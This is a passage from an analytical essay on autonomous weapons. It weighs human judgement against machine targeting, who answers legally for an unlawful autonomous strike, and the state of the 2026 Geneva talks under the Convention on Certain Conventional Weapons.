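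A closer precedent for present plans is a version of the Tomahawk missile that the Navy built in the 1980s, which flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and then searched for it by radar. The Navy never used it against an enemy. Deveraux cites Paul Scharre's view that commanders hesitate to fire such an expensive weapon without knowing where the target is. Deveraux treats cost as a problem that cheap drones will solve, since a force could launch them by the hundred. But the high price also made commanders find out more before they fired, and if that restraint disappears, written rules will have to replace it.

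### Judgement at the moment of attack

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, defends the opposite view. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, and he gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still concludes that giving such decisions to machines would be a mistake.

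Ramos's reason is that in ground combat, things that look alike often mean different things. A person at an upstairs window may be about to shoot or may be hanging out washing. A soldier judges intentions and context, while software compares pixel patterns with what it has learned.

This is uncertain as an argument about accuracy. Ramos had experienced men, several sources of information and the authority to wait, and he still made the wrong decision. He accepts that software might have noticed a contradiction he missed. AI has also become much better at interpreting images and situations, so it is risky to assume it will never match a soldier at telling a rifle from a broom. If accuracy were the only test, the answer could change with the next model and differ between tasks.

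But accuracy is not the only test. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that critics wrongly imagine a weapon "deciding" to kill as a person does. The paper's reply is that critics can instead object that a machine now fills a role that people thought depended on human judgement, however the machine works inside. This objection explains why a more accurate machine might not satisfy them, but anyone who makes it also has to explain why a family should face a higher risk of death so that a person can fill the role.

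The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that a weapon that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians might still attack soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded. Deveraux replies that an army can forbid the use of autonomous weapons against people on foot, and Sparrow agrees that surrender is easier to recognise in some other kinds of warfare.

Ramos and Deveraux disagree less than the slogans suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Deveraux expects the first ones to operate far from civilians and friendly troops, and suggests that policy could bar them from targeting people and wheeled vehicles. The hard cases are targets such as a van in a town, where an earlier judgement may no longer hold and someone has to be able to check the target again.

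They differ more over what to do under pressure. Deveraux argues that an attack needs less certainty about its targets if the enemy is about to overrun a position. The law lets commanders act on what is feasible at the time. But under this kind of pressure, which Ramos's platoon also faced, retreating soldiers, civilians and enemies are most likely to be mixed together. A weapon that required less certainty would therefore make more mistakes in the situations where mistakes are easiest to make.

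### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Ramos told his commander at once that "it was my decision and my responsibility". With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who can say that so simply. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find rocket launchers, and it destroys a farmer's truck and kills the driver. Who should answer for this depends on why it happened.

| Cause | Who could most plausibly answer |
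|---|---|
| The commander knew that similar trucks were common there | The commander |
| The operator entered the wrong boundary | The operator, and perhaps those who trained them |
| Officials skipped a test that would have revealed the fault | Those officials, though probably not in a criminal court |
| The software failed in a way that nobody could have expected | The state, but perhaps no individual |

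A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, so an honest mistake with an autonomous weapon may not be a crime. The same applies to an honest mistake with a rifle, but with an autonomous weapon several people may each have made a small error, none serious enough to punish. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but this rule fits autonomous weapons badly because a drone cannot commit a crime. A court would more likely examine the commander's own decision to launch the drone.

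A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. It can compensate the victim's family, fix the software and change its rules. These measures are important, but they give an individual officer less reason to be careful than the prospect of a trial does. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to these accountability concerns.

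Deveraux mainly proposes investigating mistakes and learning from them. He points out that a commander need not lose their job over a mistake, since investigators may find that faulty software or bad intelligence caused it. This is fair, but learning from a mistake and assigning blame for it need separate inquiries. Aviation safety investigators get honest accounts partly because they are not looking for someone to punish. A database on the same model would help engineers prevent future accidents, but another body would still have to decide whether anyone broke the law.

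Both inquiries need evidence, so the Senate committee's requirement to record the data and logic behind each choice of target could do more for accountability than the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". The requirement would work only if the record survived, and a drone that explodes while out of contact may leave none. The commander's instructions, the software version and the test results would still exist, so an army could at least require units to keep those.

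### The talks in Geneva

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Experts had already agreed on some shared language about human control after years of talks. In 2019 they agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". According to Deveraux, they added in their 2023 report that states should limit a weapon's targets, the length and scale of its operation and the area it covers, and should train its operators.

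Most armed forces could accept this language because it sets no numerical limits. One government could restrict a weapon to ten minutes and a single field, while another could allow two days and a province. A general standard of control has been harder to agree on.

The United States opposes a treaty and the use of the word "control". In a 2018 paper, it gave a favourable example of what it wants to keep, an autonomous weapon that could attack only inside an enemy headquarters complex. It compared this to shelling the complex with artillery. The comparison is reasonable when everything inside the boundary is a military objective, but it does not extend to a boundary drawn around a town.

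Britain considers existing law effective, and its own standard of context-appropriate human involvement would fit most of the 2023 language with little change. Russia has rejected even the term meaningful human control. In 2024 it called the term "inappropriate" for the talks because it considered it political rather than legal.

The convention works by consensus, so any of these governments can block an agreement. The conference decided to "elaborate" an instrument but did not settle whether it would be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments on both sides of the treaty debate could accept the wording. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and it would change little for a commander if it repeated the 2023 limits and left each government to choose the figures.
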